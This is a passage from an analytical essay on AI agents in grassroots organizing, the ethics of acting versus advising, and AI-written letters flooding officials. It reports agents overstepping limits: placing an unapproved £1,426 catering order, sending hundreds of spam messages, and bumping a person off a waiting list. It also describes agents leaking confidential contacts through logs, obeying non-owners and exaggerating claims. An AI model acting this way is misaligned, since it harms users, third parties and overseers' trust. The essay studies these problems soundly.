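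Agents can also commit money that nobody has approved. The website for a technology meetup in Manchester on April 1, 2026 credited the whole event to an agent named Gaskell (OpenClaw Manchester, 2026), but Semafor reports that there were seven agents and three human overseers, and that one agent lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval. An agent may not need a payment card to do this, since some caterers and halls accept orders by email and send the bill later. A rule that requires approval for every payment could therefore miss the order, and the agent's user might have to pay for it. Requiring approval for any message that accepts a price would work better.

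An agent that sends reminders can send far too many. Software engineer Chris Boyd gave his OpenClaw agent access to iMessage, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and wrote to random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). An agent that makes bookings can also harm people outside the campaign. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* describes an agent that reportedly removed another person from a waiting list. Similarly, an agent told to book a hall for Tuesday might find that a choir has already reserved it, and the choir would not want the agent to resolve the conflict on its own.

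### A record of everyone who took part

A person who organizes a building by knocking on doors keeps much of what she learns in her head, but an agent needs it in writing. The agent stores names, phone numbers and free evenings to arrange shifts and lifts, and its inbox also holds whatever else people tell it. In the tenant's case, that could include which neighbours are behind on rent and which ones asked whether they could be evicted for speaking.

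Agents are poor at keeping such material private. When Semafor's reporter asked Gaskell which other journalists it had contacted, it refused, calling the list confidential. But when the reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions, it provided names and parts of the correspondence. Khubair Nazir, the student behind the project, said the agents cannot tell a public conversation from a private one. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies, also documents agents that obeyed people other than their owners. A landlord might therefore be able to get the speakers' list just by asking the agent in the right way.

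An agent's logs can reveal as much as the list. Willison used data that the Village's website loads for any visitor to reconstruct, almost minute by minute, how the email to Pike was sent, including the address. The Village deliberately publishes its agents' work and warns email recipients that it does. A campaign would keep its logs private, but they would contain the same kind of detail, and a court or government agency could demand them.

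Fight for the Future's *AI SNITCHES*, an open letter to six technology companies, asks them to build agents whose data nobody can subpoena and to let anyone in a private conversation block agents from it. The letter is advocacy and documents no case of authorities obtaining an agent's records of a protest. Its concern for people who never chose the tool applies well to volunteer work, because a neighbour who replies to the tenant's invitation has no say in where the reply is stored.

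Chenoweth reports that workshop participants worried about surveillance of movements that depend on online organizing. Yet some of their own suggestions, such as monitoring activists' stress levels and predicting who might be an infiltrator, would create more records that a repressive government could seize. Those records could endanger people more than an attendance list would. The tenant can more simply limit what is recorded by leaving people's reasons for coming off her sign-up form and using the invitation to ask neighbours to bring questions about eviction to her door.

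### Whether automation leaves more time for relationships

Anderson and Oso argue that AI should take over repetitive work so organizers can spend their time building relationships. Their example of an overflowing inbox supports this, since a would-be volunteer who never gets an answer has no relationship with the group.

Participants in Chenoweth's workshop warned that relying too heavily on AI could bypass the messy deliberation that energizes movements. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a June 2026 trial in which residents of a month-long community in California used 239 personal agents. It raises the concern that people whose agents take part for them may read fewer proposals, hear fewer opposing arguments and feel less responsible for the outcome.

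The trial was not political, and its own organizers wrote the account, but it includes a small example of arranging transport. One resident told an agent that a trip to the coast would be nice, which meant finding shared rides. The agent passed the idea to other residents' agents, but the group formed only after a person who had heard about the plan from an agent posted it in the community's chat. Introductions also had to wait for people. When an introduction succeeded, the agents typically finished negotiating in about five seconds, while the two people took a median of 20 hours to agree. Some residents ended up with more promising meetings than they could fit in, and faster coordination would not give volunteers more free time either.

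The disagreement is about whether an organizer can separate the chores from the relationships. Phoning a volunteer to fill Wednesday's shift is a chore, but during the call she may also mention that she is exhausted or that her brother might help. An agent could record both remarks, but it could not be the friend she shows up for even when she is tired.

The park cleanup offers some evidence for each side. The agents' formal requests for human helpers got no response, but their writing attracted interest, which personal ties then increased. One volunteer said that an article the agents had written on why parks stay dirty had caught their attention. Another, Alice, promoted the project on Tumblr, signed up to bring a group of four, and worked out attendance with other volunteers on the project's public page, where she joked that the robots still had to work out that everyone was coming on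 Saturday at noon.

No study appears to have tested whether volunteers coordinated by an AI agent stay as long as those coordinated by a person. Researchers could randomly assign new volunteers to an agent or a human coordinator and count how many still take shifts six months later. They would also have to track what organizers did with the time the agent saved them, since organizers could use it for more outreach.

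The tenant loses little if the agent sends every reminder for a single hearing. But if she hopes for a tenants' association afterwards, she could have the agent prepare a short list for one volunteer on each floor and let those volunteers knock on doors.

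## Whether acting calls for stricter limits than advising

An agent could help the tenant fill the council hearing without contacting anyone itself, by suggesting which neighbours to recruit first, writing the invitation and drawing up a list of speakers. If the agent also sends the invitations, the words and the purpose stay the same, but there is a case for holding it to stricter limits. These could range from a cap on the number of recipients to a complete ban on political outreach by agents.

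The case rests on five premises:

1. Advice has outside effects only if the user later chooses to act on it.
2. Delegated action reaches recipients who have agreed to nothing.
3. The user's own time limits what advice can cause, but it does not limit what an agent can do.
4. An agent's mistakes can multiply before anyone notices them.
5. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent acts than when a person acts on its advice.

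If these premises are true, AI companies and lawmakers should restrict mobilization delegated to AI agents more tightly than advice about it. Each premise must describe a real difference between acting and advising, because a shared risk would justify limits on both.

### The user's later choice

Many people share the intuition that a person is less responsible for a harm when someone else's free choice comes between the person's act and the harm. Anthropic relies on this intuition in the constitution it uses to train its Claude models, which gives the example that a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, even if both acted wrongly. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated a similar principle for the law, under which a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first person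 of criminal responsibility. Capps, in a University of Chicago dissertation, describes the version that the legal scholar Sanford Kadish made influential, in which someone whose act leads to a crime only through another person's voluntary action has not committed that crime. Courts can still convict the helper, but under separate rules about accomplices.

Justifying the intuition is harder. Bazargan-Forward points out in *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (2016) that Kadish himself found its origin "a bit mysterious". Probability explains part of the intuition. Suppose a general tip gives a 20% chance that the tenant will write to her neighbours, and writing to them gives a 50% chance that somebody complains. The tip then carries a 10% risk of a complaint, compared with 50% if the agent sends the messages itself.

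The gap narrows as the advice becomes more complete. If the agent has written and addressed all 300 invitations and the tenant only has to press a button, there may be a 95% chance that she does. The risk is then 47.5%, almost the same as if the agent had sent them. A detailed plan with a ready script can therefore matter nearly as much as sending the invitations. The petition experiments described above also suggest that help with planning gets more people to act than facts do.

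Bazargan-Forward adds that a person who enables a harm can create more risk than the person who acts. In his example, the enabler's act has about a 90% chance of leading to harm through one possible helper, while another possible helper, if she steps in instead, creates a risk of only 5%. An AI model that advises many people can be in a similar position. If 1,000 organizers ask how to phone voters late at night without drawing complaints, and 50 of them do it, each of the 50 has run one bad campaign, while the model has contributed to all of them. Anthropic accordingly describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as more like policies than individual choices.

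Hart and Honoré's principle also requires that the second person be "not acting in concert with the first". The locksmith and the burglar are not working together. But an agent that has the tenant's goal, plans her campaign and writes her messages is working with her in the ordinary sense, so her decision to press the button does not break the causal link between the agent and the result the way the burglar's decision does for the locksmith. The principle is therefore a better defense of giving general information than of making a plan for one user.

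Some philosophers doubt that a later choice matters in itself. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, argues that people who freely and culpably contribute to a harm are partly responsible for it, in proportion to their contribution, whether or not another person's choice came in between. John Gardner's *Complicity and causality* also holds that complicity requires causal contribution, against the view that a person can share in a wrong without making any difference to it. On either account, the agent's responsibility depends on how much it contributed. If the tenant would never have organized anything without the agent's plan, giving her that plan may contribute far more than sending an invitation she had already written.

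Delegated action also does not always remove the user's choice. When the tenant confirms a message before it is sent, she has seen exactly what will go out and to whom. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, found that narrowing people's options did not necessarily make them feel less responsible, as long as they still had some meaningful choice. Approving or rejecting a specific message can be such a choice, though probably not when the user is tapping through the two-hundredth request.

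One objection is that the agent has already shaped what the tenant wants to approve. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when they keep final approval. This concern is serious, but it applies to advice as much as to action. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses a single category, "action distortion", for AI use that could lead people to act against their own values and for actions AI takes on their behalf that conflict with those values.

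The argument for stricter limits tends to overlook the recipient's choice. After an agent sends an invitation, the neighbour who receives it still decides whether to come. If a user's free choice shields an adviser from responsibility for what the user does, the neighbour's choice should shield the agent from responsibility for who attends. It does not excuse the contact itself, because the neighbour did not choose the interruption, the use of her phone number or any false statement in the message. The premise about free choice therefore supports limits on how agents contact people much better than it supports limits on what they ask people to do.

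### What lawyers may tell a client

Lawyers both advise clients and act for them, so their profession has had to decide when each is acceptable. Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.2* forbids a lawyer to "counsel" a client to engage in conduct that the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent, or to "assist" the client in it, but allows the lawyer to discuss the legal consequences of anything the client proposes. Its wording on this point follows the American Bar Association's model rule.

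The rule forbids some advice as well as action. The bar association's official comment, quoted by Mondaq, distinguishes an analysis of questionable conduct from a recommendation of how to commit a crime and get away with it. A lawyer could tell the tenants' group that staying in the council chamber after closing time is trespass, and what the penalty is, but not which door the guards leave unlocked, although that is only information. On the scale of delegation, the limit for lawyers falls within the advising level, before anyone sends a message or books a room.

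The rule for lawyers does not distinguish between advising and acting when the work is lawful. A lawyer who may advise a client about a council hearing may also write to the council on the client's behalf. The comparison with lawyers therefore supports limits on unlawful mobilization, including detailed plans for it, but gives no reason to restrict an agent that invites people to a public meeting.

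The ethics of a lawyer's advice depend largely on what the lawyer knows about the client's plans. *Counseling or Assisting Illegality or Fraud*, a teaching page from the University of Missouri–Kansas City, raises the question of whether a lawyer breaks the rule merely by providing information that the client is sure to act on. An AI model that answers a single question can seldom tell what the user will do, but an agent with access to the group's email may have processed the discussion of who is willing to be arrested. Giving a model access to an inbox can therefore change the ethics of its advice, even if the model never sends anything.

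Lawyers can also lose their licences, but an AI agent has none, so a similar rule would have to bind the company that offers the agent.

### When advice was the crime

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 US Supreme Court decision, shows that governments sometimes restrict advice itself. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign organization that the Secretary of State has designated as terrorist. Material support includes training, services and expert advice as well as money and goods.

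The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights group in Los Angeles, had taught the Kurdistan Workers' Party, an armed group in Turkey, to file human rights complaints with the United Nations and had helped it make peace overtures to the Turkish government. The project wanted to continue this work and asked the courts to rule that the Constitution protected it. The Free Speech Center's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010)* recounts how the Supreme Court ruled against the project, six to three. The government had argued that the law against supporting terrorist groups mainly regulated conduct. Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed. He held that the law restricted speech because of its content, which normally requires an exceptionally good justification, but found that preventing terrorism was one. He reasoned that even peaceful help frees up resources that a group can use for violence and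 gives it legitimacy that helps it recruit and raise money.

The ruling counts against the view that advice is harmless until somebody acts on it. Margulies (2011), in *Advising Terrorism*, disagrees with critics who compare the decision to McCarthyism, and describes the Court's concern as the human capital of designated groups. An agent that files a complaint for a group produces only that complaint, but members who have learned to file complaints can continue after the agent is gone.

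The Court distinguished coordinated advocacy from independent advocacy. Americans could still argue for the PKK's cause on their own, and broke the law only if they worked with the PKK. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought this distinction arbitrary because both kinds of advocacy carried the same risks. It would not help separate an AI agent's advice from its actions, since the agent coordinates with its principal in both.

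Advice about ordinary politics does not need equally severe limits. Cole (2012), in *The First Amendment's Borders*, notes that the Court in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* stressed that the law did not restrict independent advocacy, concerned national security and foreign affairs, and covered only foreign organizations. A federal appeals court later held that the government could not ban advocacy coordinated with a domestic organization that it had labelled terrorist. Cole represented the Humanitarian Law Project, so he is not neutral, but his worry about the decision's logic is reasonable. He asks whether a government that may punish peaceful help because it could indirectly assist later crimes could also ban peaceful environmental advocacy coordinated with Greenpeace, whose members sometimes trespass as civil disobedience. Restricting advice as tightly as action would be consistent,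 but it could make much normal political work impossible.

### One text sent three ways

The premises about recipients, time and mistakes are easier to judge by comparing different ways of sending the same message. Suppose the tenant wants to text 300 neighbours the date of the hearing and ask them to come. She could type each text herself, use a mail merge to insert each name into a template, or give an agent a standing instruction to invite people and deal with their replies.

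The neighbours have not agreed to be contacted in any of these cases. The texts are equally intrusive, and the neighbours may not be able to tell them apart. Campaign staff and volunteers have long sent unsolicited messages to strangers. Lack of consent is therefore a reason for rules about all unsolicited contact, and a rule that covered only agents would miss most of the problem.

When a neighbour replies to the hand-typed text or the mail merge, the tenant reads the reply, but a reply to the agent goes to software the neighbour never chose to use. The premise about consent therefore has more force for the conversation than for the invitation.

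The three methods differ more clearly in the time they take. Typing 300 texts at two minutes each takes ten hours. A mail merge might take an hour to prepare and almost no time to send, so ordinary software had already removed most of the limit that time places on outreach. The agent removes the rest by answering questions, following up with people who did not respond and looking for more people to invite.

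One person's time has never limited organizations the way it limits individuals. A campaign with 100 volunteers can text 30,000 people in the ten hours that a tenant working alone needs to text 300. A rule that kept agents to the pace of a single human would preserve the campaign's advantage over the tenant.

Human staff do impose another kind of limit, however. Among 100 volunteers, a few will probably notice that a message is misleading and refuse to send it, or complain to a journalist. A model can also refuse, but 100 copies of the same model are likely to react alike, so the campaign has in effect one volunteer with one conscience. This is a better argument for limits than the number of hours saved. (Cheap messages also reveal less about how much their senders care, a problem mainly for the officials who receive them.)

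A mail merge with the wrong room number also misleads 300 people at once, but they all get the same mistake, and one correction to the same list can fix it. An agent that writes each message separately might promise one neighbour a lift, tell another that the landlord cannot evict people who speak, and tell a third that a legal aid office supports the campaign. The tenant would have to read every message to find the errors. In the AI Village emails described earlier, agents exaggerated a charity's polite refusal until they were claiming a worldwide deployment.

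Mistaken advice can spread as well. A model that gives the wrong registration deadline may give it to every organizer who asks. Each of them can check it before acting, though many won't. The tenant can create a similar chance to check by having the agent write to ten neighbours first and then wait a day. That would not catch every error, but an error in the first messages would reach only ten people before the tenant had a chance to correct it.

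### Who answers for an agent's acts

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent is an actor in society and no longer just a tool. It warns that because legal systems developed for human operators, there is a "responsibility gap" in which nobody is responsible for harm that occurs. Responsibility is even less clear when an agent hires people, as a campaign's agent might hire somebody to put up posters.

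*The Start Button Problem* (2025) supports nearly the opposite conclusion. When a person accepts a delegated task, they also accept responsibility for it. A program cannot refuse to be started, so it never accepts the task, and responsibility does not transfer to it. Current models can decline requests, which weakens this contrast, but they still have no money to pay damages and no job to lose.

In one of Bazargan-Forward's examples, a construction worker negligently leaves the keys in a bulldozer, and a vandal takes it for a destructive joyride. In another, the worker forgets to lock the parking brake, and a gale pushes the bulldozer into someone's property. The worker is at fault both times, but only the vandal is a second wrongdoer who can share the blame. The tenant can pass some of the blame to her agent only if it resembles the vandal. If it resembles the gale, the company that built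 it may still share the blame with her.

Kaiserman describes criminal law's "innocent agent" rule, under which a person who uses an innocent human being to commit a crime counts as having committed it herself. If courts treated AI agents the same way, they could easily assign responsibility for what the principal intended. A landlord who ordered an agent to tell tenants that the hearing had moved would count as having told them himself.

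The difficult cases are those in which the agent does something its principal neither ordered nor foresaw. For example, an agent running a tenant's campaign might invent an endorsement from a legal aid office. The tenant started the campaign, one company may have trained the model, and another may have built the product around it. Each contributed to the false endorsement, but perhaps none of them knew about it. This can happen only when the agent makes a decision that its principal does not check.

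Advice also blurs responsibility. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could pay to punish people who had acted selfishly after receiving advice. They punished equally whether the advice came from an AI or a human, but considered the AI advisers less responsible than the human ones. In *Don't blame me*, participants who had a choice divided responsibility among themselves, the AI system and its developer. These findings concern how people assign blame, which may differ from how they should, but they suggest that confusion about an AI's share of responsibility begins before it acts on its own.

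### People for whom advice is not enough

Stricter limits on acting than on advising favor people who can carry out the advice themselves. Suppose a man who cannot type because of a spinal injury, and who controls his computer with his eyes, wants 40 friends to come to a hearing about his bus route. A well-worded invitation does not help him much if he must enter and address it 40 times. An agent that sends it does for him what other people do by hand, and a carer could do the same without facing any special restriction.

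Requiring users to approve every message an agent sends burdens some people more than others. If a disabled user needs a minute to confirm each message, he would spend five hours approving 300 of them, while someone who needs ten seconds would spend 50 minutes. A company could exempt disabled users, but they would have to reveal a disability to get a normal service. It would be simpler to let everyone approve the text and the list of recipients once, together.

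People without staff have a similar complaint. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that broad access to agents that can manage activist campaigns could strengthen grassroots groups, but that agents could also amplify the influence of elites. Removing all limits would not guarantee that grassroots groups come out ahead, because the landlords' association can run agents too, and can afford more of them. A ban would leave the tenant with no help, while a campaign would still have its volunteers. A cap of 500 recipients per user would constrain the campaign but hardly affect her.

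For dissidents, the danger is rules that depend on local law. A ban on helping with unlawful assemblies is most severe where a government has made nearly all assemblies unlawful. Agents also create records that the police could seize, so a dissident might be wise not to use one, but she can judge that risk better than an AI company can. No published study appears to have measured how much limits on agents burden dissidents or disabled users.

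This objection can justify only so much. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that agents that know their users' preferences could attend public processes for them and greatly widen representation, though it accepts that people may not want AI to replace human participation entirely. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 746 people helped to divide up a budget for AI safety. They preferred joining the deliberation themselves to having an agent represent them, and preferred having an agent to giving their views to a single AI that reasoned alone. Taking part has a value that a representative cannot fully supply. But the man with the bus route wants his friends in the room, and an agent that invites them increases the number of people who take part without replacing him.

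### Companies as gatekeepers

The company that sells the agent will often be the one applying the limits. If it decides which campaigns deserve help, it gains a power over politics that no voter gave it. An essay in Lawfare makes a related criticism of Anthropic's constitution, arguing that calling the document a constitution lends a corporate product the symbolic authority of public law, and that Anthropic plays down where the power to shape AI behaviour lies.

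Cole's criticism of the *Holder* decision helps identify the most worrying limits. The Court reasoned in part that support makes a designated group seem legitimate. Cole objects that this amounts to suppressing a message because the government disapproves of it. An AI company that refused to help a tenants' union for fear of legitimizing it would be making the same kind of judgment. The union could not challenge the refusal under the First Amendment, which restricts the government, not private companies.

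A company that sets no limits is still a gatekeeper, because that choice favours campaigns with the most contacts and the fewest scruples. It can, however, choose limits that require little political judgment. A cap on recipients, or a requirement that a person approve the text, applies equally to the tenant and her landlord. A rule against helping "harmful" causes leaves the company to decide which causes are harmful. The gatekeeper objection is therefore strongest against limits based on a campaign's aims, but it also applies to advice, because refusing to advise restricts what people can learn about politics.

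### A coach to a sit-in

Some requests force a company to consider what the request is for. Suppose the tenants lose the vote, and 40 of them plan to occupy the lobby of the city's housing office until the police remove them. The organizer describes the plan to her agent and asks it to book a coach.

Accomplice law can be harsh. Kaiserman cites cases in which courts treated people as guilty for holding a thief's baby while he emptied a cash register, or for bringing lunch to a man making illegal liquor. By that standard, knowingly booking the coach could easily count as helping. Kaiserman considers the standard unjust because it ignores how much each person contributed.

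The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin distinguish people who carry out a wrong together from those who contribute to it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their work, counts a bank robbery's getaway driver among those who carry out the wrong, along with consultants who customize and install a database that an oppressive regime uses to track innocent people. Other contributions vary in how large and how essential they are. The coach is not very essential, because the tenants could take a city bus, and any of them could still decide to stay outside with a placard. An agent that ran the occupation under a standing instruction, recruiting people and telling them when to sit down, would be closer to the consultants.

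If the occupation were a crime, the lawyers' rule would bar a lawyer from booking the coach or recommending a way past the guards, but not from explaining the penalty for trespass. The New York Legal Ethics Reporter notes that New York's rule refers to "illegal" conduct where the model rule has "criminal", so a sit-in that broke only a minor, non-criminal regulation might be off limits for a New York lawyer but acceptable elsewhere.

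Moral complicity also requires that the act be wrong, and many people think that peaceful civil disobedience can be illegal without being wrong. A company may still refuse to book the coach to protect itself legally. But if it refuses because the occupation is a crime, it has the same reason to refuse to write a detailed plan. A model that drew up an hour-by-hour schedule for the occupation and then declined to book the coach would have refused the smaller contribution. Refusal also puts candid organizers at a disadvantage, because one who asked only for a coach to the housing office at three o'clock, without mentioning the occupation, would probably get it.

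### Where the premises hold

The five premises carry more weight as the principal checks less of what the agent does. The table lists batch approval twice, once for a single template and once for individually written messages.

| Level | User's choice | Recipients' consent | Time | Mistakes | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-message approval | No difference from advice if the user reads each message | Same problem as a text sent by hand | Confirmations still take time | User can catch them one by one | Rests largely with the user |
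| Batch approval, one template | No difference if the user reads the text and the list | Same problem as a mail merge | Limit mostly gone, as with a mail merge | One error reaches everyone, but is easy to correct | Rests largely with the user |
| Batch approval, individual messages | Missing for every unread message | Same, with more use of personal details | Limit mostly gone | Errors differ and are hard to find | Unclear for unread messages |
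| Standing instruction | Covers the goal but not each act | Extends to whole conversations | Limit gone | Can build on one another | Unclear for acts the user did not foresee |
| Agent's own initiative | Missing | Extends to whole conversations | Limit gone | User may not know that anything is happening | Shifts towards the company |

When the user approves each message before the agent sends it, the agent needs few limits beyond those that apply to advice. If a company allows its model to write an invitation, it is hard to see why the model should not also send it to a person the user has named, once the user has read it. Honesty rules should apply equally to drafts and sent messages, since the user may send a draft within seconds. When the user approves one template for a batch of messages, the agent should follow the rules that already make sense for a mail merge.

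The argument for stricter limits does largely succeed for a standing instruction, mainly because no one checks the agent's decisions about whom to contact and what to tell them. The limits should therefore apply to those decisions. The tenant could fix the list of recipients, set an end date, and have the agent pass her any question that her approved answers do not cover. This would be somewhat less convenient for her, and the man who cannot type could use the same arrangement.

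An agent that starts a campaign on its own initiative has no instruction to justify it. Anthropic holds uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than instructed behaviour, and compares it to a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments without being asked. The agent can easily avoid this problem by asking before it writes to anyone. If the tenant then agrees to the invitation and the list, sending the invitation is her choice, even though the agent suggested it.

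## What mass messages tell officials when agents send them

Suppose the tenant's campaign brings the council 200 letters in favour of the rent rule. After the first dozen, the councillors will find few new arguments. The rest are still evidence of public support, because each one took somebody half an hour or more, and people seldom give up their time for a cause they don't care about. Phone calls and filled seats in the council chamber are evidence for the same reason.

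An agent can write and send a letter without taking much of anyone's time. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, asks, "How do I know what really matters to the public anymore?" He says government has relied on the effort of participating to show how strongly people feel, and AI could reduce that effort to zero.

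### A letter as a signal

The political economist Susanne Lohmann put this idea into a formal model in 1993, in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*. In the model, a leader must decide whether to keep or replace a policy. Each citizen has a little information from experience about how well the policy works, which the leader lacks. Citizens can write, sign or march, which takes time or money. The leader counts how many did so and then decides.

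Lohmann calls people extremists if they would want a policy gone whatever their experience of it, so a leader learns nothing about the policy from their protest. Moderates protest only if their own experience has been bad, so their protest is informative. The leader cannot tell the two groups apart in a crowd but has a rough idea of how many extremists there are, subtracts that number from the turnout, and changes the policy if enough people remain. A march of 5,000 could sway a leader who expected 1,000 extremists but not one who expected 4,900.

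In the model, a moderate acts only if the benefit of a new policy, multiplied by the chance that one more person will tip the decision, outweighs the effort of acting. When acting takes a lot of effort, most moderates stay home and hope others will act. Making action easier can therefore help the leader at first. But if it takes almost no effort, people with very mild preferences will act too, and the leader can no longer infer much from any one person's action.

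An invented example shows how large the loss can be. A city has 10,000 residents, and 1,000 of them care strongly about the rent rule. Without agents, 10% of those who care strongly write to the council, and so do 0.5% of the rest. The council gets 100 letters from people who care strongly and 45 from everyone else. Because someone who cares strongly is 20 times as likely to write, a letter raises the probability that its author cares strongly from 10% to about 69%.

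If agents raise the two rates to 60% and 40%, the council gets 4,200 letters, 29 times as many as before, and 3,600 of them come from people who do not care strongly. A letter then multiplies the odds that its author cares strongly by only 1.5, which raises the probability from 10% for a random resident to about 14%.

Agents also make the total number of letters less useful. If 2,000 residents cared strongly instead of 1,000, the total would rise from 145 to 240 without agents, an increase of two thirds, but only from 4,200 to 4,400 with them, an increase of 5%. It would rise almost as much, to 4,380, if nobody's feelings changed but agents became slightly more popular, so that 42% of the less interested residents wrote instead of 40%. The council could not tell which had happened.

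If a council can't distinguish a letter a resident wrote herself from letters sent by agents, it has to treat hers as weak evidence too. Dylan Plummer, a campaign adviser at the environmental group Sierra Club, says in Planning Magazine that the more AI comments people submit, the less credible all comments become.

The result depends on whom the agents help. If they raised the rates to 60% and 3%, a letter would still multiply the odds by 20, and the council would hear from more of the people who care. An agent that needs instructions for each hearing might come close to this, but one acting on a standing instruction would not. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that takes a person's objection to housing projects and automatically submits it against every project under review. A planning officer who receives that objection learns nothing about the project, since the objector may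 never have heard of it.

How much officials can learn also depends on what the agent does for the tenant. An agent that writes to the council in her neighbours' names removes the effort that made their letters informative. If it invites them to the hearing instead, it can make attending a little easier with a reminder and a lift, but it can't attend for them, so those who come still have to give up a Thursday evening.

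### Effort also depends on free time

Writing a letter is harder for some people than for others. A retired lawyer might finish one in 20 minutes, while someone with two jobs and limited English may need a week to find the time and may doubt that the council would read it.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 residents who care strongly have the time and practice to write letters, and 18% of them write, while only 2% of the other half do. The average is still 10%, but 90 of the 100 letters come from the first half. If agents raise the share who write to 60% in both halves, each half sends 300 letters. The council then learns less about how much any one author cares, but the letters from residents who care strongly no longer come mainly from those with time to spare.

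Real participation is often this lopsided. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick matched people who had spoken at planning and zoning meetings around Boston with voter records. Older people, men, long-time residents and homeowners were overrepresented among the speakers, who opposed new housing far more than the general public did. The speakers had made a real effort to take part, but a council that assumed their views were typical would have misjudged public opinion.

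The people who answer written consultations are also unrepresentative of the population. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that people aged 35 to 54 were 48% of individual respondents but 26% of the population. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 were 1% of respondents and nearly 6% of the population, although youth vaping was one of the main subjects.

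Easier ways to take part can bring in people who did not take part before. Kelly Hickler, a planner quoted by Planning Magazine, says that online comments widened participation to people with caring duties, shift work or disabilities. Agents could widen participation further because they can explain a rule, fill in the form and handle the follow-up, which are most of what makes dealing with a government tiring.

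When agents reduce the effort of writing to officials, the number of messages could become better evidence of how many people hold a view, but it would be worse evidence of how much they care. If every resident took part without effort, the count would amount to a referendum, and a family facing eviction would have the same weight as a driver mildly annoyed about parking. Agents are a long way from producing such a count, because the most capable ones are paid services and many people use none. For now, a council could easily end up with letters that are weak evidence of how strongly people feel and that still come mostly from better-off residents.

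### Whether officials can tell the difference

Officials could still learn some of what they used to learn from constituents' letters if they recognized the AI-written ones and gave them less weight. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators do this in 2020, using GPT-3, an early language model far weaker than today's. Posing as constituents, they sent about 32,000 emails on issues such as gun control, health and education to some 7,000 American state legislators. People wrote some of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the rest, and the researchers counted the replies.

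Legislators' offices answered 17.3% of the emails written by humans and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3. The gap was statistically significant but small, and there was almost no gap on guns and health policy. Some legislators said afterwards that they had spotted fakes because the emails lacked local detail, or because their districts were so small that they would have recognized the sender's name.

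A staff member may politely answer a letter she has doubts about, so a reply does not prove that the letter persuaded or even fooled anyone. The experiment does suggest that most offices were not screening for AI when the technology was cruder than it is now. A current model can look up the name of a local school or a closed bus route in seconds, so missing local detail is no longer much of a clue that AI wrote a letter. In a small enough district, officials can still use their knowledge of constituents to help judge whether a letter is real.

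### AI-written casework in Britain

Six years later, British officials say they often do recognize AI writing, mainly because there is so much of it. The Guardian reported on 8 November 2026 that councils, MPs' offices and other bodies were struggling with letters written by chatbots. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) describes the report in detail. Hollie Wickens, who has spent ten years handling constituents' problems for a Labour MP, said half the emails her office gets are "some form of AI". She finds them denser and harder to untangle than the ones people used to write.

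Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, said complaints used to run to about two pages and most are now around ten times as long. The longest she knew of was 200 pages. The complaints are about ordinary subjects, such as missed bin collections, social care and objections to building plans, but chatbots tend to turn them into legal claims, sometimes citing statutes from another country or cases that don't exist. Councils get no extra money when complaints increase.

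These are impressions from people who do the work, and nobody has audited the inboxes to check them. Staff identify AI text by its length, bullet points and certain stock phrases, so they will miss a short, plain message from a chatbot and may suspect a resident who uses bullet points. The few hard figures are less dramatic. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests (legal demands for official records) in 2025–26, only 5% more than the previous peak two years earlier.

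Writing two careful pages to an official used to take more work than reading them. Now a resident can produce 20 pages with AI in minutes, and a caseworker needs much of a morning to find out what the person wants. According to Jim Moore, an employee relations specialist quoted by Media Drum World, many AI-written letters to employers leave out what the complainant wants.

### How widespread agentic flooding is

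Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, call this kind of surge "agentic flooding". They define it as occurring when AI agents increase the number or complexity of requests to a government service enough to put it under substantial strain. Their broad definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

One study covered 13 areas of government in 12 countries. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might be affected by AI. Other model calls collected evidence on most of them, and a human reviewer decided which to keep. A case counted only if AI could plausibly make requests easier to submit, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Eighty-four cases in 11 countries met these criteria, and government officials attributed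 the change to AI in 58 of them.

Requests had become more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some letters were more than 4,000 pages long. In 87% of cases, the changes came from legally sophisticated text that took little effort to produce. People still handled the rest of the process themselves, and the researchers found no clear sign of agents navigating government websites on their own. Nearly all of this counts as drafting on the scale of delegation set out earlier.

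The paper acknowledges that its method cannot show that AI caused the surges, or how common flooding is. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. The method also favours text, because officials can recognize a chatbot's prose but not a box it has ticked. If agents were already filling in short forms in large numbers, the study would probably have missed it.

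Most of the 84 cases involve people seeking a benefit, a refund or a court ruling for themselves, not political mobilization. Effort was never supposed to matter for those requests, so a disabled person's claim is no weaker because a chatbot made it easy to write. Only 27% of the cases concern public participation, regulatory complaints or access to information. A few were organized campaigns, such as mass challenges to voters' registrations.

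Schmitz and colleagues judge the effects so far to be moderate and expect governments to cope. They worry more about how governments will do it, because the quickest remedies make services harder for everyone to use.

### 90,835 answers about disposable vapes

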